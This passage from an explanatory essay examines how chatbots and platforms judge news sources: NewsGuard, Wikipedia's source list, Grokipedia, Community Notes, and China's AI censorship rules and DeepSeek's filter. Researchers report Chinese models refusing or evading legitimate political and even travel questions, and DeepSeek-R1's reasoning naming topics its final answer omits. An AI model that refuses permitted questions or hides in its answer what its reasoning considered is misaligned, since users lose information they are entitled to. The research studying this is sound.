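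NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine criteria to everyone, publishes its reasons and prints publishers' objections. It argues that there is no liberal or conservative way to run a corrections policy. This is a better defence of the criteria than of the analysts' judgement on those worth 22 and 18 points. Low scores for conservative outlets don't prove bias either, for the same reason that more flags against one party don't. The ratings by Republicans in Mosleh's Twitter study make it hard to blame such a gap entirely on the politics of professional raters, though that study didn't test NewsGuard's own scores.

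In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that NewsGuard and another rating organisation had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Advertisers use the ratings to avoid placing adverts on unreliable sites. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods, ratings and customers' identities.

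NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages, then asked it to withdraw the demand and, in February 2026, sued. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) rests on the principle that the First Amendment restrains governments and protects private speakers. The company claims that the FTC is punishing it for its journalism. The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

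Ferguson gave the agency's fullest answer in March, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The order describes an investigation into whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands, and Ferguson argues that its speech can't have been the reason it received one, because the others hadn't published what NewsGuard had. He adds that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation and that NewsGuard had kept publishing as before. NewsGuard had put those costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

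The FTC dropped the demand on 16 April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The agency told the court that it no longer needed the documents because of a settlement with three advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars those companies from directing advertisers' money based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" or views about the veracity of news reporting, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard says the settlement makes its position worse by cutting it off from advertising agencies. Later that month, a judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm.

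NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that by early October the appeal judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm it had suffered. The appeal still seems to be undecided. The FTC has since obtained a similar order against Havas, the last of the six big agencies, and courts have approved the settlements.

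If competing agencies agreed on a common standard for "misinformation", as the FTC alleges, the agreement could break competition law even if every rating on the list were correct. But an order aimed only at collusion wouldn't need to restrict how an agency acting alone uses judgements about accuracy. Ferguson's 2024 post objected to whose speech suffered as well as to the agreement. The orders bind advertising agencies, not AI companies, so a developer may still license the ratings, though it may now worry that doing so would make it a target.

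### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's volunteers also rate publishers. This usually starts when editors disagree about whether an article may cite an outlet, and one of them raises the question on a public noticeboard. Others reply with examples of the outlet's mistakes or corrections. For a major decision, someone opens a "request for comment", a formal discussion that typically lasts about a month. An editor who took no part then closes it and states the outcome. The closer is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes.

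When Wikipedia editors have discussed a source repeatedly, they record the outcome in a list of "perennial sources", with links to the discussions. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Deprecation, the strongest, means that editors should almost never cite the source, and the software warns anyone who tries to add it. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first to be deprecated, in 2017, followed by Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats and the Grayzone on the left. A rating can also depend on the subject. In 2024, editors decided that the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but not on every subject.

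Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its leading critics, called in 2025 for the abolition of what he calls its source blacklists, which he thinks exclude conservative and other minority views. Defenders can reply that anyone may read the reasons for a decision about a source and argue for a different one, which few commercial systems allow. They have more difficulty showing that the participants are representative. A few dozen volunteers with strong feelings and free time may decide the status of a newspaper with millions of readers, and its reporting will then tend to disappear from the articles that developers use for training.

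The list is also a guide for encyclopaedia editors, and it doesn't rate individual statements. A "generally unreliable" outlet may publish a correct report, and editors can cite even a deprecated outlet for its own opinion. A developer who copied the list into a search filter would lose those exceptions.

### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its owner, Elon Musk, considers Wikipedia biased to the left. Grok writes the articles, and users can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. This replaces a crowd of volunteers with one company's model and whatever instructions the company gives it.

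Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia's text derived from Wikipedia, although its articles were much longer. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects had changed more than others. Grokipedia's sources differed greatly from Wikipedia's and included many more outlets that Wikipedia's editors call generally unreliable or have blacklisted. It had dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which promotes conspiracy theories, and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

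Using Wikipedia's ratings to judge Grokipedia is somewhat circular, since Grokipedia exists because Musk rejects Wikipedia's judgement. But Grokipedia also cited more sources that outside researchers rate as low quality, and it cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site that almost any rating system would score poorly. An article about neo-Nazism might reasonably link to such a site without endorsing it. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect from an encyclopaedia with weaker source selection, whatever its politics.

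Other companies' chatbots can draw on Grokipedia. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited it in answers to several of the newspaper's test questions. A chatbot that does this is relying on another model's unsigned judgement about sources, which the user may mistake for independent confirmation.

### Do the judges agree?

Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into one score for each of 11,520 sites. The agreement makes it unlikely that any one rater's scores are arbitrary, but it can't rule out a bias that all the experts share, which was Uscinski's objection to agreement among fact-checkers.

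Rating lists that correlate highly can still give very different estimates of misinformation, as in the study of 2016 election news that Xiao and Mayer cite. Two raters may rank 100 outlets in nearly the same order, while one fails the bottom 10 and the other the bottom 35. A filter's operator chooses the cut-off, which matters as much as the order.

A developer might have the model rate sources instead of relying on the raters. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with human experts (0.50). So when several models rate the same source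 highly, their ratings shouldn't count as independent opinions.

All nine showed a liberal lean in their ratings of American outlets. When the researchers told a model to take on a partisan identity, its ratings shifted strongly towards that side, which means that an operator could tilt a chatbot's sense of credibility with one sentence in the system prompt and no list at all. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate. It's less clear that they would be harder to tilt, since following the operator's instructions is part of what developers train them to do. (Another option is to let politically opposed groups rate sources together, as Community Notes does with corrections.)

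### What gets in when nobody selects

Each selector described so far can exclude something worth reading, but a search that treats every page equally will tend to favour whoever publishes the most. The Pravda network, for example, is a group of about 150 websites, in dozens of languages, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in enormous quantities. Few people visit the sites, and researchers suspect that they are aimed mainly at search engines and AI companies' crawlers.

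In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. An earlier NewsGuard test of Russian false stories gave a similar figure, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Of 570 answers, 152 contained the false story and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The other 389 debunked it, declined to answer or otherwise avoided it. NewsGuard also estimates that one Russian operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to promote 207 false claims. It doesn't name the operation alongside that estimate, but it also counted 207 claims in its Pravda report.

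NewsGuard asks about false stories it already knows are circulating. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it will produce far more failures than a random sample of questions, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. NewsGuard also sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates in four chatbots, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to Pravda sites. They concluded that the cause was mostly a lack of good sources. The chatbots used reliable outlets when those had written about a subject, and referred to Pravda sites mainly in answers to narrow questions that hardly anyone else had covered.

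If they are right, a short block list would keep most Pravda content out of chatbot answers. Little would be lost, because the network produces almost no reporting of its own, and few people who want a wide range of views in a chatbot would miss it. But the block list wouldn't fill the gap in reliable coverage that let the network in. When no reliable outlet has covered a question, the filtered search returns nothing useful, and the chatbot should tell the user so instead of answering from memory.

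## Can agreement between opposed groups replace an appointed authority?

Anyone who rates sources, whether a company or a group of volunteer editors, is eventually accused of bias. X's Community Notes tries to do without appointed judges. Users write and rate the notes, and X shows only those supported by people who usually disagree with each other, a rule researchers call bridging. Meta has replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system.

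If two people who have disagreed about most earlier notes both approve of a new one, shared politics is unlikely to be the reason, so the note is more likely to be good. This partly answers Uscinski's objection that fact-checkers may agree because they share a bias.

Mixed crowds also have some experimental support. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study in which a small, politically balanced group of ordinary people matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. It cites another in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts, so mixed crowds may judge technical claims less well.

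### How the algorithm works

X originally approved a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). But people tended to approve of notes from their own side, so a large enough faction could get a note approved without support from the other side. X dropped the rule in February 2022.

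The replacement doesn't ask anyone about their politics. It converts each rating to a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and then finds the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater's term measures how generously that person rates notes in general. The two positions are points on a single axis, which the algorithm learns from who agrees with whom. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and side-taking. According to Bertani and colleagues, it must reach 0.40.

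In the United States, the learned axis is close to the usual left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

In an invented example, a post says the last minimum-wage rise "wiped out youth employment". Note A calls this employers' propaganda. Note B gives the official figure, a fall of 1%, and adds that it doesn't show how much of the fall the wage rise caused. The raters form two camps, at +1 and −1 on the axis. The general mean is 0.3 and every rater's term is 0.

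| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note's position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Old majority rule (84%) | Passes | Fails |
| Bridging rule (0.40) | Fails | Passes |

For Note A, the formula has to give 1 for one camp and 0 for the other, which it does with 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5. For Note B, it has to give 0.8 for both camps, which is 0.3 + 0.5. Another thousand enthusiasts from the +1 camp would barely change Note A's own term of 0.2, because the note's position already accounts for their support.

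The real system estimates everyone's values at once and pulls them towards zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X now also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups, and rejects notes whose position is 0.5 or more from the centre in either direction. Each version still uses a single axis.

### What gets through

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on health. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, cites a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines have an unusually large body of good evidence, so I wouldn't assume that notes on immigration or Gaza are as accurate.

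It's also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from bridging. Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge 160 notes, half from before the 2022 change and half from after. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes the difference could be due to chance.

The main drawback is that most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed the notes written up to March 2025 in which users argued that a post was misleading. X had shown 12% of them and marked 3% as unhelpful. The other 85% had not received enough ratings from a diverse enough group for a verdict.

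Notes are also slow. In early 2025, half of the successful ones took more than 15 hours after the post went up. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that a post on X gets half of its reposts in about six hours.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at American posts on which someone had proposed a note. A note eventually appeared on 12.9% of those by right-leaning users and 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. They had no data on deleted posts, so the gap would be exaggerated if left-leaning users delete corrected posts more often. Renault and colleagues' count shows a difference in the same direction, and they found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X's users that could explain it.

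The subject of a note affects its chances more than the side of the person it corrects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure was 39% for notes about scams and impersonation. Divisive accounts on both sides are rarely corrected. Notes appeared on about 3% of Elon Musk's posts that had a proposed note, and on fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

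Election notes may be worse than notes about scams, but Andreou and Sirivianos found a pattern that is harder to explain by quality. They refitted the model to 213 million ratings with a second learned axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may deserve their low scores, and adding the axis wouldn't get them published under the current rule. But the single-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis found these notes helpful.

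### Agreement and truth

Two opposed groups can share a mistake. In 1750, a note recommending bloodletting would presumably have won support from every political faction. Raters also judge a note's helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as its truth. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews how Meta's system did in the American midterms.

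The opposite mistake, rejecting a well-supported note, is probably more common because either side can block a note. If the camps in the invented example are equal in size and everyone at +1 approves of a note, it still fails unless at least 40% of the −1 camp approves too. The strength of the evidence affects the result only through people's ratings. If one party comes to reject a fact about vaccines, notes that state the fact will stop appearing, even though the fact itself hasn't changed.

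The rule treats both sides alike, and a post without a note stays up, so the system doesn't filter out anyone's arguments. But one party may dispute more facts than the other, and the system will then under-correct that party.

Raters can also coordinate. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs, which reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account that had made the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. That might have happened without the appeal, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could change which notes appear.

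X has added defences, including software that looks for cliques of raters and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note gathers more ratings (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026). In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. They propose a version that also estimates each rater's quality.

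Even without manipulation, a small minority of raters casts most of the ratings, and *Trust the crowd* warns that participants are disproportionately heavy users of X. They may have more in common with each other than their positions on the axis suggest.

### Notes written by language models

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run language models that propose notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of successful notes by 86%. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a successful note had proposals only from AI writers, and 30% had proposals only from people.

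Most of the AI notes come from X itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that six accounts running X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 55% of all successful notes in September 2026. DiResta argues that X has used this to take back much of the power it had handed to users. X's engineers can reply that mixed raters still have to approve every note, and that users' requests and replies determine which posts the program receives. Both points are fair, but a program that writes over half of the successful notes has a lot of influence over which falsehoods get corrected, even if every note is accurate.

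The Community Writer is also the clearest example of training language models on bridged ratings. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further on what raters had found helpful. A second customised Grok predicts whether raters will accept a draft, and the program discards drafts that seem likely to fail. Another model tracks the early ratings of each published proposal and deletes the proposal if it seems unlikely to succeed. In June, the program drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 succeeded.

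This second Grok does much the same job as a reward model, except that its standard comes from a politically mixed crowd instead of a company's raters. It also shares the crowd's weakness, which is that a sound note can fail because one side rejects it. A model trained to predict approval can't distinguish such a note from a bad one, so the program may drop it before any human sees it.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In one version of their analysis, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage in that comparison because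 the AI writer usually had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

### Could a chatbot check its answers this way?

No large chatbot appears to select its sources or check its everyday answers by agreement between opposed groups. X's specially trained version of Grok comes closest, but it writes notes for the public to rate rather than answering private questions.

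The most obvious obstacle is the number of ratings. Miller and colleagues say that a note on Community Notes effectively needs ten ratings to succeed. At that rate, a chatbot that gave 100 million answers a day would need a billion ratings daily, nearly five times the total in Andreou and Sirivianos's data for the program's whole history. Answers would also wait hours for a verdict, and strangers would have to read people's private conversations.

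Training a model to predict the ratings would avoid the wait, but suitable data is scarce. X publishes its ratings but prohibits developers from using its content to train large general-purpose models ("foundation or frontier models"). Meta and TikTok had not published their algorithms or ratings, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

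Rating sources would be much more practical. Ten ratings for each of the 35,000 outlets that NewsGuard covers would total only 350,000, and the results would last for months. But an operator would still have to find raters who knew the smaller outlets, and an accurate newspaper that one side detests would fail, just as a note does.

An operator would also have to decide what to do when the groups disagree. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give the user some reply. If it withheld every answer that lacked support from both sides, users would get no answer on the subjects where they most want to compare arguments. It could instead use agreement only to decide which statements to make without qualification, and present the rest with the evidence and the objections. That would keep contested views in the answer, but it would also add an undeserved qualification to any well-established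 fact that one side rejects.

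## How does China combine truth and political rules for language models?

In China, the state decides which political positions are acceptable, whereas Community Notes leaves the judgement to people who usually disagree with each other. Chinese companies enforce the state's decisions with the same keyword lists, classifiers and tests that they use against pornography, fraud and false medical advice. The main rules are public, and DeepSeek, a leading developer, has published the instructions for its own filter, so readers can trace the system from the law down to a single withdrawn answer.

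### Two aims in one law

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or university develops without offering them to the public.

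Article 4 sets both political and accuracy requirements. Its first item requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity, harms the nation's image, or is "fake and harmful information". The fifth item requires providers to take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable. Article 7 also requires them to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

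These duties often require the same thing. If a chatbot invents a chemical leak in Shanghai, its answer is false and could also cause a panic. But a true statement can harm a nation's image. An accurate account of the famine after the Great Leap Forward would include the death toll, which a provider worried about the first item might leave out. Article 14 gives that provider more reason to omit it, because a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report the content to the authorities.

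The government says its rules are meant to support the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Chinese commentators often treat political content as one technical hazard among many. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists "ideological infiltration" alongside data pollution, model defects and privacy leaks. An engineer quoted in the article argues that people won't dare to use AI widely until they know how safe it is. Few governments would disagree, and many also ban incitement to violence or ethnic hatred. China's list of banned content is unusual because it covers so much political argument that is lawful elsewhere.

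Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

### What a company has to build

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets numerical requirements for these duties. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is partly meant to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

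| Part of the system | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Training sources | Reject a source if over 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Answers to those questions | At least 90% of a sample free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse 95% or more of a sample |
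| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample |

The 31 risks include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The first eight are listed under content that violates socialist core values. This group covers subversion, harm to the national image, pornography and terrorism. It also includes "false and harmful information", so the standard classes harmful falsehoods as a kind of political violation.

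The keyword library must contain at least 200 entries for each of those eight risks, one of which is false information. Keyword matching can detect a subject but not whether a statement about it is false. If a company adds the name of an invented earthquake to its library, the software will match both the rumour and a sentence explaining that no earthquake happened, so a classifier or a person would have to tell them apart.

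The standard describes accuracy partly as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This works well enough for settled facts, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, but on contested claims it favours the majority view. OpenAI's rule about how widely people accept a view also does this to some extent. In China, however, the state restricts what newspapers and websites can publish, so it has considerable influence over mainstream perception.

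Accuracy is also tested less strictly than political safety. An assessor has to measure how often the model refuses and how many of its answers contain a listed risk. For accuracy in general, the assessor only has to confirm that the company has technical measures to improve it. The rules set no minimum share of correct answers. Gross inaccuracy is one of the 31 listed risks, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial ones.

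#### Refusing and answering

The questions that a model *should* answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by blocking every question about politics. The assessor draws at least 300 of these questions and at least 300 that the model should refuse. To pass with 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

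However, an answer about the political system must also avoid harming the national image. Giving the official account is the easiest way to satisfy both requirements. So the limit on refusals may lead models to refuse less often but give more one-sided answers, which a tester who only counts refusals would record as an improvement. Under the standard, the model should answer everything that isn't obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content. But a cautious company can refuse a question that appears in neither question bank without failing the refusal test, because that question doesn't affect either refusal rate.

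The Chinese study *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) shows how a political position can become the correct answer in a safety test. It gave models multiple-choice questions about risky content, including one on the sovereignty of Ren'ai Reef, which the Philippines also claims and where it keeps a grounded warship. DeepSeek-V3 chose an option that the evaluators called a "misjudgment". DeepSeek-R1 didn't choose an option, and the evaluators called its reply safe. The next example, which counted towards the same kind of safety score, tested whether the models could recognise the promotion of extremism.

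#### What changed in 2026

Nothing seems to have replaced the 2023 Measures or the 2025 standard, but regulators have been adding to them. The CAC's draft rules on human-like AI services (December 2025), open for public comment until 25 January 2026, cover products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. In January 2026, the committee responsible for the national standard issued a draft guideline on the security of AI applications.

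A companion standard covers training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and notes that the draft's definition of safety includes both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET also translated the final general standard, and doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

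### Approved news and political proofreading

China combined these two kinds of control in journalism before it had chatbots. Websites licensed to carry news may republish it only from state-approved outlets, which the CAC lists. The October 2021 list had 1,358 entries, including newspapers, broadcasters and government accounts. The CAC dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations, from that edition.

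It's unclear whether chatbots apply the list when they search the web. The Measures leave news services to separate state rules, so an app that reprints whole articles would presumably have to follow it. It's less obvious that a chatbot would have to if it reads several pages and writes its own summary. The standard's source rules cover training data and use the 5% test, not the list. A tester could ask Chinese chatbots about current events and compare their citations with the list, but a close match might only mean that the search engine ranks official outlets highly.

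Proofreading software combines fact-checking and political rules more openly than chatbots do. Chinese publishers commonly sort mistakes into political errors, errors of knowledge and errors of language. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, markets a review tool called Renmin Shenjiao. Such a tool might list an official's outdated job title alongside a description of Taiwan as a country. The first correction fixes a fact that anyone can look up, while the second enforces a political position. An editor sees both suggestions and can tell the difference, which a chatbot's user often can't.

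### DeepSeek's published filter

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 reasoning model, includes the instructions for the filter on the company's official service. Software first checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the question and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven rules. V3 writes an analysis and lists the number of each rule the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system then decides whether to withdraw the answer.

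This is a guard classifier that reads its policy text when it runs, like gpt-oss-safeguard and unlike Qwen3Guard. The same list of rules covers accuracy, politics and ordinary safety:

| What the answer should not contain | What the rule tests |
|---|---|
| False or harmful medical advice | Partly truth |
| Legal interpretations with no legitimate basis | Mainly truth |
| Promises of services that the assistant can't perform | Truth about the product |
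| Predictions of events that could cause strong negative emotions, such as a stock market crash | Likely effect, even if the forecast is reasonable |
| Glorification of "counter-mainstream culture" | Position |
| Anything contrary to "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations" | Whatever those policies require |

The rule about local policies doesn't specify any political view, so V3 has to infer from its training which policies apply and what they forbid. DeepSeek could specify a view by adding a sentence, and it encourages other developers who use R1 to build similar filters and customise the rules. Its report doesn't include the keyword list, which may contain more political detail than the rules do.

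As a truth check, the design has the same weakness as gpt-oss-safeguard, because V3 relies only on its memory. The same report gives V3's accuracy as 24.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 68.0% on a Chinese counterpart. The filter also reviews a conversation only if the question matches a keyword. If a user asks when the Battle of Hastings took place and R1 wrongly answers 1065, V3 will probably not review the answer.

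The filter is better suited to politics, because a list of names and events can easily pick out sensitive questions. An answer that breaks the medical rule gets the number 11, and one that breaks the rule on local policies gets 2. Users see only that the answer has disappeared, but an investigator with the logs could count how often each rule led to a withdrawal.

### What the answers show

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Pan and Xu asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such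 as "sorry" or "I am unable".

When researchers asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Accuracy differed less consistently between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models tested. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range, though BaiChuan had refused most of the questions.

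Some of the inaccurate answers were evasive. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model gave an answer that left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law. Others were fabricated, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A truth check should catch this kind of error, and if political filtering caused it, the filtering made the model less accurate about a plain fact.

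Pan and Xu treat an inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it makes correct information harder to obtain. They acknowledge that missing training data can also cause such answers. A model trained on almost no text about Liu might guess, as models do about obscure people everywhere. An invented answer alone isn't enough to tell whether a censor removed the facts, or at what stage.

#### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

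Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and these steps are another kind of evidence. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used them to audit DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They also included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

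Only 12 of the 646 requests (1.9%) produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics had either problem, but this is limited evidence of a difference, because a sample of 20 would contain no failures about one time in ten even if the failure rate were 11%. Qiu and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference between the two groups in how many topic words from the reasoning also appeared in the answers.

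DeepSeek's 1.9% and Pan and Xu's 36% are compatible. Pan and Xu count a polite refusal as a refusal, but in the audit it would count as an answer that drops the topic. The questions also differed, and a request to comment on a social issue may be easier to deflect than a direct question about a dissident.

To estimate what R1 would have answered without interference, the researchers then gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" were often in the expected answers but missing from the real ones. In answers on broad topics, "innovation" and "enhance" were more frequent than expected, and Qiu and colleagues note that both are common in the People's Daily.

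This part of the evidence is much weaker. R1 normally writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, so V3's response to that reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for an uncensored answer. V3 may have been discussing the reasoning rather than the topic, which would explain words like "comment", "dimension" and "objective". V3 is also a DeepSeek model with its own restrictions, and "innovation" is common in business writing as well as propaganda. The 72 answers that dropped their topic are better evidence because that count doesn't depend on V3.

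### Orders, caution or missing data?

The documents show that Chinese companies must make their models refuse some political questions, and that DeepSeek runs a filter with a rule about local policies, but they don't show what caused any particular answer. DeepSeek's service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" to four of the audit's requests, and that message clearly comes from a filter. An evasive answer, however, could come from the model's training, from the text it learned from, or from a general tendency to avoid contentious subjects.

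General caution about politics can't explain most of the refusals. Thirty of Pan and Xu's questions concerned less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and historical events that Chinese media can discuss. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these than of the more sensitive ones, and the gap with the American models narrowed. A company could still block more than the law requires because it fears a penalty. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek wouldn't give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong, and it seems unlikely that any official asked for that restriction.

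Missing training data is harder to rule out as an explanation for refusals. Pan and Xu confirmed that their less sensitive subjects were available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, but those are also the subjects that a model trained on the Chinese internet should know most about. If the model lacked information about the other subjects, it might reply "I do not know", which the researchers counted as a refusal. So missing data could also explain the result of this comparison.

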